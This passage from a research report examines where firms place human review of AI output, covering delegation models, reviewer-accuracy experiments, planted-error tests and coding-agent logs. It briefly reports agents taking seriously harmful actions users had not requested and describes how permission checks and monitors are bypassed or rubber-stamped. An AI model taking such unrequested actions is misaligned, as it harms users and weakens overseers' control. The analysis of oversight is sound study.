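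Decentralisation can work better than central control even when coordination matters a great deal. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, model division managers who know their local conditions and may distort what they report. In the model, a greater need to coordinate makes the managers communicate better with each other and worse with headquarters. For example, the refund and store-credit teams might agree on a joint limit more easily than either would give the AI office an honest account of its agent.

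The closest real-world evidence is about ordinary technology spending. McElheran (2014), in *Delegation in Multi-Establishment Firms*, studied who had authority over IT investments at individual business sites. Companies tended to delegate when local information and adaptation mattered more, and to centralise when coordination within the firm mattered more. Many let some sites buy for themselves while controlling purchases centrally at others. These findings are correlations, and buying IT is a different decision from setting a review limit, but they fit the theory.

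Companies can use budgets to delegate decisions without giving up control. *Decentralization of the Capital Budgeting Authority* derives two limits that sort investment proposals into those a division approves itself, those it rejects itself, and those it sends to headquarters. In *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011), headquarters gives a division manager a spending account for small projects. It audits projects above a set size and pays for them in full.

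The retailer could borrow both parts of Malenko's scheme. The refund team would get one account for clerks' wages and wrong payments, so that it bears both costs. Leadership would examine any agent able to pay out more than a set total, and would pay for whatever review it ordered. The executive who demanded review of the 0.5% agent would then pay the $4 a claim from his or her own budget. However, Malenko's managers want to spend too much on projects, while a project team may want to spend too little on review. A team with such an account might be tempted to save on clerks now and hope that the losses surface next year.

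Companies should also delegate more when proposals are expensive to investigate, according to *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998), which treats delegation as a way to save on investigation. If a shared logging system lets the AI office compare every agent's errors in an afternoon, this reason for leaving decisions with the teams becomes weaker.

Good measurement can also lead leadership to delegate more. Aghion and Tirole argue that when a company can measure a manager's results, it can rely on bonuses and budgets and interfere less. They cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran mature businesses largely through financial targets but involved itself closely in high-tech ones, whose results were harder to judge. A company following this pattern would let the project team decide how to review an established refund agent whose losses are known, while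 leadership would be more involved in decisions about a new agent that negotiates with suppliers.

A reviewer's reporting line affects their incentives and independence. If the person who approves the refund agent's checkpoints reports to the head of customer service, whose bonus depends on quick refunds, the second approval is likely to repeat the team's errors. A separate line to a risk executive makes the judgements more independent, but gives the project manager two superiors. According to Aghion and Tirole, superiors with different aims may each investigate more carefully and be more likely to veto a proposal. If they decide by negotiation, the subordinate may play one against the other. A company with two reporting lines therefore needs to state in advance whose objection is final.

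### Authority between people and AI

The same theory can address whether a person or the AI should have the final say on a case. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the superior's investigation in Aghion and Tirole's model with an AI that learns the best option with a known probability. If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI doesn't find the best option, so the person puts in less effort and may "fall asleep at the wheel". The person works harder when they have the final say, but their effort still falls as the AI improves.

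This can make a better AI worse for the company. In one worked case, a person with no AI always finds an answer. Suppose that answer gives the company 80% of the best possible value. If the company adds an AI that finds the best option 37.5% of the time, and gives it authority when it does, the person finds an answer only 62.5% of the time, so the company's expected value falls to 69% of the best possible. The AI has to find the best option more than 75% of the time before the company does better than it would with no AI.

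Athey and colleagues find that a company might therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or even a biased one whose choices the person dislikes enough to work harder to avoid them. A retailer could hardly defend making its refund agent worse on purpose, and paying clerks for the errors they find seems a more sensible first step. The model leaves out such incentives because it covers only how authority is allocated. It does show a risk in splitting the placement decision between leadership and the project team. If leadership buys a better AI while the team manages the clerks as before, neither may notice that the clerks have stopped reading closely.

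### Blame, politics and missing evidence

These models all assume that decision-makers have fairly orderly motives, but real executives also want to avoid blame. A project that fails after an executive approved it can damage a career, while few people hear about a good project that the executive blocked. Suppose each bad project in the table above loses $100,000, but the executive treats it as a $300,000 loss. With two screeners, the executive will require both to approve a project, although requiring only one approval would earn the company $440,000 more. A project manager whose promotion depends on launches has the opposite bias, toward approving projects.

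Concern about blame can also lead companies to add checkpoints that catch few errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Otherwise, the approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not control. A manager could add a clerk's sign-off mainly to shift blame to the clerk, and none of the formulas would account for it.

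Internal politics can also override the economics. *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* reports a survey of chief executives and chief financial officers around the world. Chief executives delegated financial decisions more when they were overloaded or needed others' input, and less when they had long tenure or a finance background, which fits Aghion and Tirole. Gut feel, the division manager's reputation and corporate politics also affected how they allocated capital. In the same way, a company might give a well-regarded manager a $500 review limit and a newcomer with the same AI agent a $100 limit.

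Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, found that early empirical work supported many implications of the theory of expertise. That work concerned companies in general, and *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the classic theories of authority largely predate modern AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) gathered research on AI at work and found only nine pieces of direct evidence on decision authority. The models' claims about AI offices, budgets and reporting lines are therefore predictions that nobody has yet confirmed for AI projects.

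Organisation charts would not be enough to test these explanations, because they show only formal authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may not propose what they expect superiors to reject. For example, if an AI office never rejects a team's checkpoint plan, the office may have no real authority, or teams may be writing plans they know it will accept.

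## Experiments on how well people review AI output

Controlled experiments can measure how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch and how many of its correct answers they overturn, because the researchers know the right answer in every case. These experiments usually compare people working alone, AI working alone, and people who decide after seeing the AI's output.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination often beat both in creative tasks, such as summarising social media posts or producing images. In decisions, such as diagnosing patients, forecasting demand or spotting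 deepfakes, it often did worse than the AI alone.

The result also depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They note that people and AI together beat either alone when the people were more accurate, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so more companies probably now have reviewers in that position.

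### Which cases to automate and which to send to people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this directly. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, with help from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, which had no internet access. The method had five steps:

1. Calibrate the AI. The researchers grouped statements by GPT-4o's raw score and counted how many in each group were true. This turned each score into a reliable probability, x, that the statement is true. If x is 0.8, accepting the AI's verdict of "true" is right 80% of the time. If x is 0.3, its verdict of "false" is right 70% of the time.
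2. Measure people. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults judged 30 statements each after seeing x. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance of winning $20. The result was a curve, V(x), the share of statements that people get right when the AI's figure is x.
3. Compare the curve with the AI's own accuracy. Where people are more accurate, send the statement to a person. Elsewhere, let the AI decide.
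4. Use the curve to predict how accurate other arrangements would be, including ones that nobody had tried.
5. Test the predictions. In September 2024, new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements.

In the first stage, people who saw the AI's figure (x) got 73.5% of statements right, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%), but they were right on different statements. When the AI was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by accepting the AI's verdict.

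The table below shows the results of the second stage. The time column gives the average over all statements, counting zero time for those the AI decided. The researchers calculated the accuracy for the AI alone and measured the other results.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see the AI's figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
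| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without seeing the figure | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals (roughly "likely false", "uncertain", "likely true") | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

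The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of these results. Taking people off the cases where the AI was confident raised accuracy by 2.6 points and more than halved the time people spent. Showing people the AI's figure on the remaining cases made no detectable difference.

People added only 1.6 points to what the AI achieved alone, but even a gain that small can be worth paying for. At the refund clerk's wage of $40 an hour, 20 seconds of work costs about 22 cents. If clerks improved on the refund agent by the same margin in the same time, their reviews would save more than they cost once an average error cost more than about $14.

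Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's assessments with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had web access. They estimated the effect from the curve they had already measured rather than rerunning the experiment, assuming that people would respond to a given probability as before. Sol alone got 86.4% of statements right. If people made every decision after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. With GPT-4o, full review had raised accuracy on the same statements from 73.3% to 74.1%.

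The best arrangement sends only 13.9% of statements to people, instead of 45.5%, and doing so adds just 0.4 points. Even this gain is uncertain. The researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and some of the apparent human advantage may come from faulty official answers.

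People did worse than they could have mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while correcting distrust of the AI would add 0.1. In earlier work, by contrast, professional radiologists judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. A company that wants to train its reviewers would first have to find out which of these problems they have.

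### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is clearest when researchers deliberately make the AI's advice wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

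When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%. Even the highest of these catch rates is below the 50% at which a $4 review of a $400 refund claim would break even. When the suggestion was right, all three groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly, so lack of skill does not explain the misses.

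The same figures show that readers also made the opposite error, giving a different, wrong rating about one time in five when the suggestion was correct. In the cost rule, these are the correct outputs that a reviewer overturns. Over the last 40 mammograms, the suggestions were right 70% of the time, while the inexperienced readers would have averaged about 62%. These readers accepted most of the wrong suggestions, but telling them to trust the AI less would have led them to reject more of the right ones too.

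Wrong AI advice can also make reviewers less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI recommendations than without AI.

Training does not reliably prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the model's suggestions for one randomly chosen group, without telling the participants. That group scored significantly lower than the other. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

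Reliable AI may also make people try less hard. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Collins quotes Ethan Mollick's account, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Athey, Bryan and Gans's model predicts this pattern.

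The fact-checkers also spent less time when the AI was confident, about 40% less at x = 1 than at x = 0.5. But this reduced the quality of their own judgement only slightly, and more precise AI information still helped them overall. Whether a better AI makes its reviewers worse therefore seems to depend on the task and the people.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A common remedy for automation bias is to make reviewers commit to a view before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested both orders with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, while the other gave theirs first. For both groups, the system then summarised where the two diagnoses agreed and disagreed and criticised each one, and the doctors could discuss the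 summary before giving a final answer.

Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85% and those who judged the case first scored 82%, but the trial was too small to confirm a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher. They were also no slower, taking about ten and a half minutes a case compared with eleven and a half.

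This is weak evidence against having doctors make their own judgement before they see the AI's. The AI alone scored 87% on average, so doctors who relied on it usually got good advice. The researchers also did not plant errors in the AI's output, and an independent first judgement should matter most when the AI is wrong.

The trial also found that when the doctor went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis often followed the doctor's, a problem a company could easily miss. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first, but only 3% of the cases where the AI went first. A company can avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the reviewer's, and hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has committed to their own.

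Everett and colleagues' results are much better than those of a trial two years earlier. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians with and without an ordinary language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring. They credit the gain to the structured workflow, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials.

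That explanation is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned doctors to the old system or the new one. Also, the 75% baseline in the later trial came from the first answers of the doctors who judged before seeing the AI, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from thinking about the case a second time.

### Time pressure, volume and rare errors

None of these experiments varied how long reviewers had or how many cases they faced. The fact-checkers chose how to spend their time and saved time mostly on claims where the AI was confident, which may be why they lost so little accuracy. A clerk whose queue has tripled has to hurry on the difficult claims too. The models of overload in earlier sections predict that catch rates fall in these conditions, but the experiments did not test that prediction.

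The experiments also gave people less to review than ordinary work would. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' study had an hour for up to six cases, and the median fact-checker finished the first stage in 44 minutes. The retailer's two clerks would each review 60 claims every working day.

Errors were far more common in the laboratory than in a system a company would deploy. The mammogram suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and GPT-4o was wrong about 27% of the statements, while the refund agent is wrong on 2% of claims. Reviewers who almost never see a mistake may stop looking for one. The consultancy BCG argues that this happens, comparing reviewers to drivers who follow satellite navigation onto an unpaved track because it has always been right before. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that reviewers behave this way.

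Rare errors are difficult to study because an experiment needs many cases to include enough of them. At a 2% error rate, a participant who reviews 30 cases has a 55% chance of seeing no errors. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch to within ten percentage points takes about 100 errors, or about 5,000 cases at that rate.

### Explanations and feedback

Having the AI explain its answers may not help reviewers catch more errors. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that even with explanations, people and AI together did not outperform the better of the two alone. A fluent argument can be as persuasive for a wrong answer as for a right one, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

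Berger and colleagues think that explanations work only if people can learn when to believe them. They recorded which studies in the meta-analysis told participants the correct answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 publications did so in any of their conditions. The researchers measured results with Hedges' g, which here is the difference, in standard deviations, between how well people and AI did together and how well the better of the two did alone. A positive value means that the combination did better.

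With explanations but no feedback, the effect size g was −0.31 (95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was +0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Only 24 results came from conditions with both, and no study varied feedback alone, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

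Neither feedback nor seeing the AI's work step by step guarantees that people will review its output well. The fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement and still trusted themselves too much. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 people checked facts with an AI that broke the task into visible steps with supporting documents. They averaged 66%, while the AI alone scored 70%.

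If Berger and colleagues are right, a company that pays for explanations should also make sure that reviewers learn how their cases ended. A refund clerk rarely finds out, because overpaid customers seldom complain. The retailer could send each clerk the results of later audits of the claims they approved. BCG suggests having the system present evidence against its own answer as well as for it. For a refund, the evidence against might be a note that the photograph shows a different model of kettle from the one ordered.

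### Personal accountability

Companies often respond to weak review by making the reviewer answerable for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether this helps. They analysed the answers of 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Every doctor diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could change the diagnosis if the two disagreed. The groups differed in what the system told them about responsibility:

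| What the doctors were told | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Doctor and AI developer share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility appear when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made practically no difference. Reminders at the point of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) and brought the doctors' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, although the drop could be due to chance. Doctors in that group had confidence that was clearly further from their actual accuracy than doctors who heard nothing about responsibility.

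Doctors in the last two groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than those in the other groups, yet one of the two finished 22 points ahead. Perhaps the reminders helped doctors choose better when to change their minds, but with only 24 doctors in each group, chance may have exaggerated the gap. Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore the reminders over time.

The cheapest lesson for a company to try is about when to prompt reviewers to recheck evidence. If a clerk and the refund agent reach different conclusions, the screen can show a prompt to recheck the disputed evidence before the clerk decides. The clerk must record a view first, and the prompt doesn't help when both make the same mistake.

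### Testing whether reviewers can review

These catch rates are a poor guide to how well a particular company's reviewers would do. The largest samples consist of people recruited online, who have no manager to answer to and no career or customers to lose. The doctors and recruiters are professionals, but they worked on written or simulated cases, where mistakes could not hurt anyone. The tasks usually lasted one session, so they cannot show how well people review after six months of approving the same agent's work.

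The experiments also don't help settle who should place a checkpoint, because the researchers decided where review happened in all of them. Liu and Wu varied who was responsible for the outcome, but none of the experiments compared a checkpoint that a project team chose with one that executives imposed.

A company's own records can't fill these gaps if they show only that somebody approved each case. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally present but can't in practice judge independently. A clerk may lack the expertise to recognise a misapplied policy, the time to read the customer's message, or access to the photograph. A clerk who has all three may still lack the authority to stop the payment. The log would show the same approval in each case. If reviewers approve nearly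 everything, the AI may be very good or the review may be ineffective, and the approval rate alone can't show which.

Kasneci and Kasneci therefore propose that companies test directly how effective their reviewers are. Their measures include the time spent per case, how often reviewers override or escalate, and the share of deliberately planted errors they detect. Their article presents no data of its own, but the experiments above give the proposal some support, because they used wrong advice to reveal failures that would not have shown up in ordinary cases.

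BCG also recommends planting errors, and telling reviewers immediately when they miss one. It suggests an easier check as well, which is to compare the share of answers reviewers reject with the error rate expected from tests before launch. If the company expected 20% of answers to be wrong and reviewers reject only 5%, there is probably a problem. If the 20% estimate is right, reviewers are catching at most 25% of the wrong answers, even if every rejection is justified.

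To test how well clerks review the refund agent's work, the retailer could add invented claims with known errors to their queue and have the payment software block those payments whatever the clerk decides. It would also add some difficult claims that the agent handled correctly, because a clerk who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If clerks catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 60% and 79%.

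The company can then find out what is missing by giving some clerks twice as long, or showing them the full message instead of the agent's summary, and seeing whether they catch more. To test whether clerks have authority, it has to follow a rejected claim to the end and check that the rejection would have stopped the payment.

Planting too many errors would spoil the test. The two clerks normally see two or three real errors among their 120 daily claims. Planting five more a day would produce 100 planted errors in four weeks, but it would roughly triple the error rate and might make the clerks more alert than usual. Planting one a day would affect their behavior less but take about five months.

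The kinds of errors planted in a test also affect what it can measure. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different things, but a test made up only of wrong amounts would not measure whether clerks notice that a summary leaves out an injury. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the AI reviewers may also have raised many mistaken objections that someone would have to read.

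A company could also use planted errors to compare review rules set by project teams with rules set by leadership, which existing research has not done. It could plant the same errors in both groups of teams, with similar agents in each. It would have to plant some errors before the rules select cases for review, to test the rules as well as the clerks.

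## What logs and interviews show about review in deployed systems

When people use AI at work, the software usually records what they approved, stopped or changed. These logs cover real work and far more cases than an experiment can, but they don't include the right answer for each case. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents came into heavy use first.

### From approving actions to watching the agent

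Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The paper also covers 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

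New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.) Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary (on the loop).

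Part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default they disliked. The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Users this keen may have trusted the agent from the start.

Not every interruption catches an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If those proportions hold for new and experienced users alike, users supplied context or a correction in only about 1.6% of turns when new and 2.9% when experienced. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August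 and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the agents that customers had built, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures may be lower. But customers may also review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. At that rate, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would review one action in 125. The share would be higher for the refund agent, since it mainly pays out money.

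Agents sometimes pause on their own to ask for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. A company that relies on these pauses lets the model partly determine where human review happens, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic argues from these findings that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the study did not compare harm under approval with harm under monitoring. Monitoring also suits code edits, which a programmer can usually undo, better than refunds.

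### Reading a 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many of them click through without reading. That may be true, but a very good agent would also produce a high rate. Three very different situations would each lead to 97% approval for 1,000 refund claims:

| Situation | Claims the agent gets wrong | Wrong claims rejected | Correct claims rejected | Wrong claims approved |
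|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, perfect clerk | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Good agent, clerk who rejects at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Poor agent, inattentive clerk | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not approve everything out of habit. However, they may reject a competent plan because they prefer another approach, while most permission prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval. Some of the gap between the 3% rejection rate for permission prompts and the 39% rate for plans would therefore exist even if everyone read every prompt carefully.

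The gap does fit with how people divide the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Reviewers who check the plan are therefore judging something people already have opinions about. A clerk could approve the refund agent's reading of the policy on a new kind of claim before the agent applies it to hundreds of customers. Someone would still have to check a sample of the claims, because an agent can carry out a good plan badly.

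The 97% approval rate also leaves out every action that no longer reaches a person, so a company that saw only that rate would not know how much its staff had exempted from review. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Tests with a known error show more clearly whether reviewers catch problems. When Anthropic asked 1,053 paid testers to approve a plainly dangerous command, they rejected it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so engineers whose own work is at risk may reject such commands more often.

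Anthropic has since changed the default. In "auto mode", a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval. To compare auto mode with manual approval in real use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

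Users chose their own mode, which weakens this comparison. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both methods were equally safe. Some engineers do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, lets the agent write code in auto mode but checks its comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so they illustrate what some customers do but provide little evidence of how common it is.

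By changing the default, the vendor also helps decide where human review happens. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans began in auto mode unless someone had already chosen another setting. Administrators can set a default for the whole company or switch auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and its platform engineering manager then set his own agent to ask before it sends messages to other people. If a company sets no default, review depends on the vendor's default and each programmer's own settings.

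None of these figures describes a typical company. The users of one coding product include individuals with no employer's rules to follow, and heavy users generate more of the prompts. The logs also end with the session, so they don't show whether a programmer who approved nothing along the way later sent the finished code to a colleague for review.

### An order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to that later review at one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. The researchers obtained records of 196,212 pull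 requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, which left about twice as many per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

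People reviewed more changes in total. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. Roughly 211 of those had a human review, up from 89, and 65 had a human comment, up from 39. But 99 had no human review at all, up from 11. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. This suggests that reviews became less thorough but doesn't prove it, since a reviewer may read good code carefully and approve it without comment.

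After the order, changes that the company had labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. These times include waiting, so reviewers did not necessarily spend longer reading. The slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took more than about 63 hours before output surged, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. Average speed across the company recovered better because more changes skipped commented review.

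Errors did not visibly increase. The share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) declined slightly overall, and it did not rise among developers after they adopted AI. Reverts should have risen if the lost human reviews had been catching many serious defects that the AI reviewers missed. He and colleagues take the absence of a rise as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Slower damage is harder to rule out. A revert happens only when someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change instead of repairing it. Per developer, bug fixes grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, and the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. Authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring. A company would have even less evidence about errors that seldom come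 to light by themselves, such as overpaid refunds.

The case shows how a leadership decision can create review work that its measure leaves out. The order counted merged changes, so executives could see the gain in output while reviewers dealt with the longer queue. Some of the extra review work would probably have come without a target, because output barely changed when the email went out. It rose by about 12% when each developer began using AI and grew further with use.

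He and colleagues report that the company moved to automated review, and later to automatic approval of some changes, but they don't specify whether executives or teams made that decision. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their output targets. The study covered one company with no limit on its AI spending, and firms with older code or tighter budgets might have had a smaller surge.

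### What practitioners in other industries expect

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners in telecoms, defence, subsea energy, car making, banking, government, aviation and business software. Nearly all described human review before action as the current default. Many expected to move later to watching the AI and intervening, but few had done so. A consultant on underwater vehicles said the plan was to build confidence first and then see how to "incrementally release the human".

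That consultant also described engineers giving a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. During a trial, the vehicle strayed off course until its emergency stop activated. IMDA advises a full governance review for this kind of change.

The interviews seem to conflict with the coding logs, in which a quarter of sessions start with no permission checks. Some of this is due to the type of work, since a mistake in a driver-assistance system can kill someone. Senior staff may also describe the official rule, while logs record what people do. At one retail bank, company policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The interviewee there accepted that this slows the bank down because it lowers risk, but also reported that staff copy AI-generated content into their work without recording where it came from. A company-wide rule for AI systems does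 not cover AI use that nobody has registered as a system.

Who made the rules depended largely on the industry. Regulators and standards bodies set many of them in defence and car making, whereas business software firms had to write their own. At a national government's digital service, about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day while the organisation was still drafting its policies, so in practice the teams decided before it did. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the answers show a range of arrangements but not how common each one is. The expected move to lighter supervision is only a forecast, and is not evidence of whether lighter supervision would be safe.

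Research on machine learning in production has not settled where review should go either. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and govern such systems. It lists as open questions when to bring in a person, which cases should come first, who should review them and how to resolve disagreements between reviewers. The studies covered human oversight less than audit or compliance, and few followed a system through long-term use. The two people who screened the studies often disagreed about which ones qualified, so another team might have assembled a different set. Still, if the answers were well established, at least one of the 44 studies would probably have included them.

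The review identifies two practical problems. Monitoring software can raise so many needless alarms that teams start to ignore them or switch them off. Responsibility is also often unclear, because developers, data engineers, subject experts and outside suppliers each control part of the system.

Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology, monitors imaging AI at multiple healthcare facilities in a way that limits how many cases reach a person. A language model extracts a diagnosis from the radiologist's written report, and the registry compares it with the imaging AI's result. Local administrators then look into the disagreements. This method uses a judgement that the radiologist has to record anyway. The retailer could similarly compare the agent's decisions with what warehouse staff write down when a returned kettle arrives.

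Such a comparison misses any error that the person and the AI share, and shared errors are more likely if the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report. The language model can also misread the report. Sometimes the right answer never becomes available. If an AI correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the record shows a warning and a patient who did not deteriorate, as it would after a false alarm.

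## What surveys show about review practice and executive ownership

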